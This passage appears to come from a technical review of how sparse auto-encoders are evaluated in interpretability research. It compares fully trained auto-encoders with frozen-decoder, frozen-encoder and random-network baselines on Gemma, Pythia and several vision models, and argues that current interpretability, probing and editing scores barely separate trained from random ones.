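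In a second version, the most common features appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four types of auto-encoder now reconstructed 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common. This failure is less surprising, because the most common tenth of the features account for about 63% of all activity under that distribution, and missing a rare one adds hardly anything to the loss. In a bird classifier, though, a plumage pattern could determine which of two species is predicted and still be too rare for the auto-encoder to learn.

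The features in these tests occurred independently, unlike beaks and wings, which tend to appear together. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again came closest to the true directions. Its advantage did not carry over to activation vectors from a real language model. There, auto-encoders with random parts did about as well as fully trained ones, both for TopK and for other types.

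### Training only part of the auto-encoder

Korznikov and colleagues ran those tests mainly on Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries. Each auto-encoder had 73,728 units. They compared full training with three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its atoms at their random starting directions, while the encoder trains.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets the atoms move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
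- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, while its thresholds and the decoder train.

The comparison used three tests besides reconstruction. The interpretability test had a language model name a unit from passages that activated it, then predict which of 100 other passages would also activate it. The probing test used the unit that best indicated a property, such as positive sentiment, and measured how accurately that unit alone predicted the property. The editing test replaced some of the unit values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the edit works, the language model places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French.

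The headline results are close. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 with full training. But the probing and editing figures come from different restricted versions, as the results for BatchTopK show:

| Version | Variance rebuilt | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
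| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

None of the three restricted versions matches full training on every measure. The frozen decoder is the best of them at probing and the worst at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder matches full training only at editing. Guessing would score 0.5 on probing and on interpretability, so the gaps are proportionally larger when scores are measured from chance. With five units, full training scores 0.35 above chance and the best restricted version scores 0.30 above it.

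The editing score averages two parts, whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail the first part and pass the second. In a later layer of Gemma and in a layer of Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained auto-encoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a tie with random ones in those layers is not informative. The test also uses a trained mask to select which units to swap. With tens of thousands of units to choose from, the mask may select a combination that works even if no single unit stands for "country".

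Korznikov and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with three random seeds. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing with one unit, and 20 of 30 for editing. Three runs are too few to treat the remaining comparisons as ties.

The restricted versions are also less random than their names suggest. Interpretability and probing depend on when a unit is active, which is determined by the encoder, and the encoder trains freely in both versions with a restricted decoder. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter baseline for these two tests, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its units scoring above 0.7 for interpretability. Even the frozen decoder's random atoms carry some information about the language model, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activation vectors.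 These atoms rebuilt 57% of the variance, compared with only 43% for completely random directions.

The soft-frozen atoms can move a good way. A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of almost 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting atom a is almost at right angles to any given feature f. If it turns towards the feature as far as the rule permits, it becomes

0.8 a + 0.6 f

and its cosine with the feature rises from about 0 to 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an atom reaching a given feature is practically zero, but the calculation is about an atom that points exactly at the feature. An atom with a cosine of 0.6 can already be useful. With a stricter minimum cosine of 0.95, which limits the cosine with the feature to about 0.31, probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. That result is harder to explain by movement, though the encoder was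 still free to train.

In these experiments, severely restricted auto-encoders score close to fully trained ones, which is strong evidence against using such scores to certify an auto-encoder. The results are much weaker evidence that full training learns nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than of sparse auto-encoders.

### Auto-encoders on random language models

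In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network but trained the auto-encoder as usual. They trained TopK auto-encoders on Pythia language models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions every weight was random, while another kept the trained vectors that represent each token (a word or part of a word). As a control, they took a trained model and gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which made the text meaningless to the model.

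A second language model generated names for 100 units from each auto-encoder, then used each name to predict which marked tokens in other passages activated the unit. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the random one.

Sparse structure in the text itself may explain this. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A layer of random weights W turns it into

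Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the sparse code z is the same, so an auto-encoder may still find it. Real networks also contain steps such as the ReLU, where this argument does not hold exactly. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps can preserve sparse structure and perhaps increase it. They do not determine which effect matters more in Pythia.

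The entropy of each unit's activity over different tokens did separate the trained models from the random ones. A unit that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. Entropy stayed low in the random models but rose in later layers of the trained ones, as one would expect if units there represent more abstract things.

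Replies in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, focus on the same difference. One respondent argues that single-token units are the easiest to name, because "active on this word" is a simple rule. Random networks have many such units, which raises their average score. Another reply quotes a similar control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer language model. The random version gave units for tokens such as "file" and "nature", but the researchers could make little sense of its other units. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess, where auto-encoders found much more structure in trained networks than in random ones.

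These replies explain the high scores but don't resolve the problem with the scoring method. A researcher who sees only an average of 0.8 still can't tell whether it comes from abstract units or from units for single words. Heap and colleagues claim no more than this, and they expect trained networks to contain structure that random ones lack.

### What has been tried on image networks

Most published controls for images randomise the auto-encoder. Klotz and colleagues did this, and only some of the scores fell. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and untrained auto-encoders on four layers of CLIP by looking at the images that activated rarely active units. Some trained units in two layers showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous, and the difference between trained and untrained units was not always sharp. They give pictures but no scores, so their comparison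 can't show how large the difference is.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used frozen decoders as a control for DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a unit from one auto-encoder, separately removed its closest match in another, and compared how each removal changed the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between auto-encoders trained from different seeds, 12% to 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size. When the second auto-encoder had a frozen decoder, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed.

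That zero was almost guaranteed. Two removals can agree that closely at the edited layer only if their atoms have a cosine similarity of at least 0.87. In 768 dimensions, even the best of 6,144 random atoms will normally have a cosine similarity below 0.2 with a given atom.

The pairs that passed are more informative, because they help test a suggestion by Korznikov and colleagues that much apparent learning consists of small adjustments. In one ordinary auto-encoder, they found that atoms were still close to their random starting directions when reconstruction had nearly stopped improving. If two atoms started in unrelated directions and each turned towards the same feature only as far as the soft-frozen rule allows, their cosine would be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In Li's three main settings, every pair that passed had a cosine above 0.7, so at least some atoms must have moved much further.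 However, Li's dictionaries were far smaller than those for Gemma. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited training, atoms from different runs can be barely more alike than random ones even when reconstruction seems to have converged.

Li also trained auto-encoders on random vectors with the same covariance as the real ones. In one DINOv2 setting, the auto-encoder trained on random vectors left 7.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 4.5% for the one trained on real vectors. It used about 376 active units per vector, compared with 76 for real vectors. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an auto-encoder has found concepts unless the code is also sparse.

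Tests with a random image classifier are rarer. *CRAFT* (2022), which finds concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation instead of an auto-encoder, includes one on a ResNet-50 with random weights. The three most relevant concepts for "chain saw" were based mainly on colour and looked very different from those in trained networks. This is encouraging, but the comparison was by eye. Colour may also play the same role in images as single words do in text. It is already present in the input, a network with random weights preserves it, and a name like "green patches" is easy to test. A random classifier could therefore also get a high average naming score.

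*The Dead Salmons* also suggests comparing a network with partly trained versions of itself. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. They trained separate auto-encoders, with the same settings, at many stages of the classifier's training, and counted a unit as class-specific if its activity for one class was more than twice that for any other.

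| Passes through the training images | Active units | Class-specific units | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 | 8% |
| 100 | 959 | 259 | 27% |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 | 31% |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 | 33% |

The photographs and the auto-encoder's settings were the same at each stage, so the increase very probably comes from what the classifier learned. But class-specific units, like Flovik's church unit, provide little information about middle-level features such as beaks or stripes. Even the first row is for a network that had already been trained on the whole training set once.

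Nobody seems to have published the full test for image classifiers, which is to train the same sparse auto-encoder on a trained classifier and a random one, then score both sets of units for interpretability in the same way. Klotz and colleagues' edited photographs would suit this test well. If units from a random ResNet-50 switched on just as reliably when an edit added spots to a bird's breast, the response would not depend on anything the classifier had learned. A random network might do well on colours and strong local patterns, given that Cao and Wu's untrained network located birds almost as well as a trained one. It would probably do worse on attributes such as bill shape, so researchers should report scores for each attribute as well as the average.

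A random classifier does not help test whether units are used, because its labels are meaningless and units have no sensible decision to affect.
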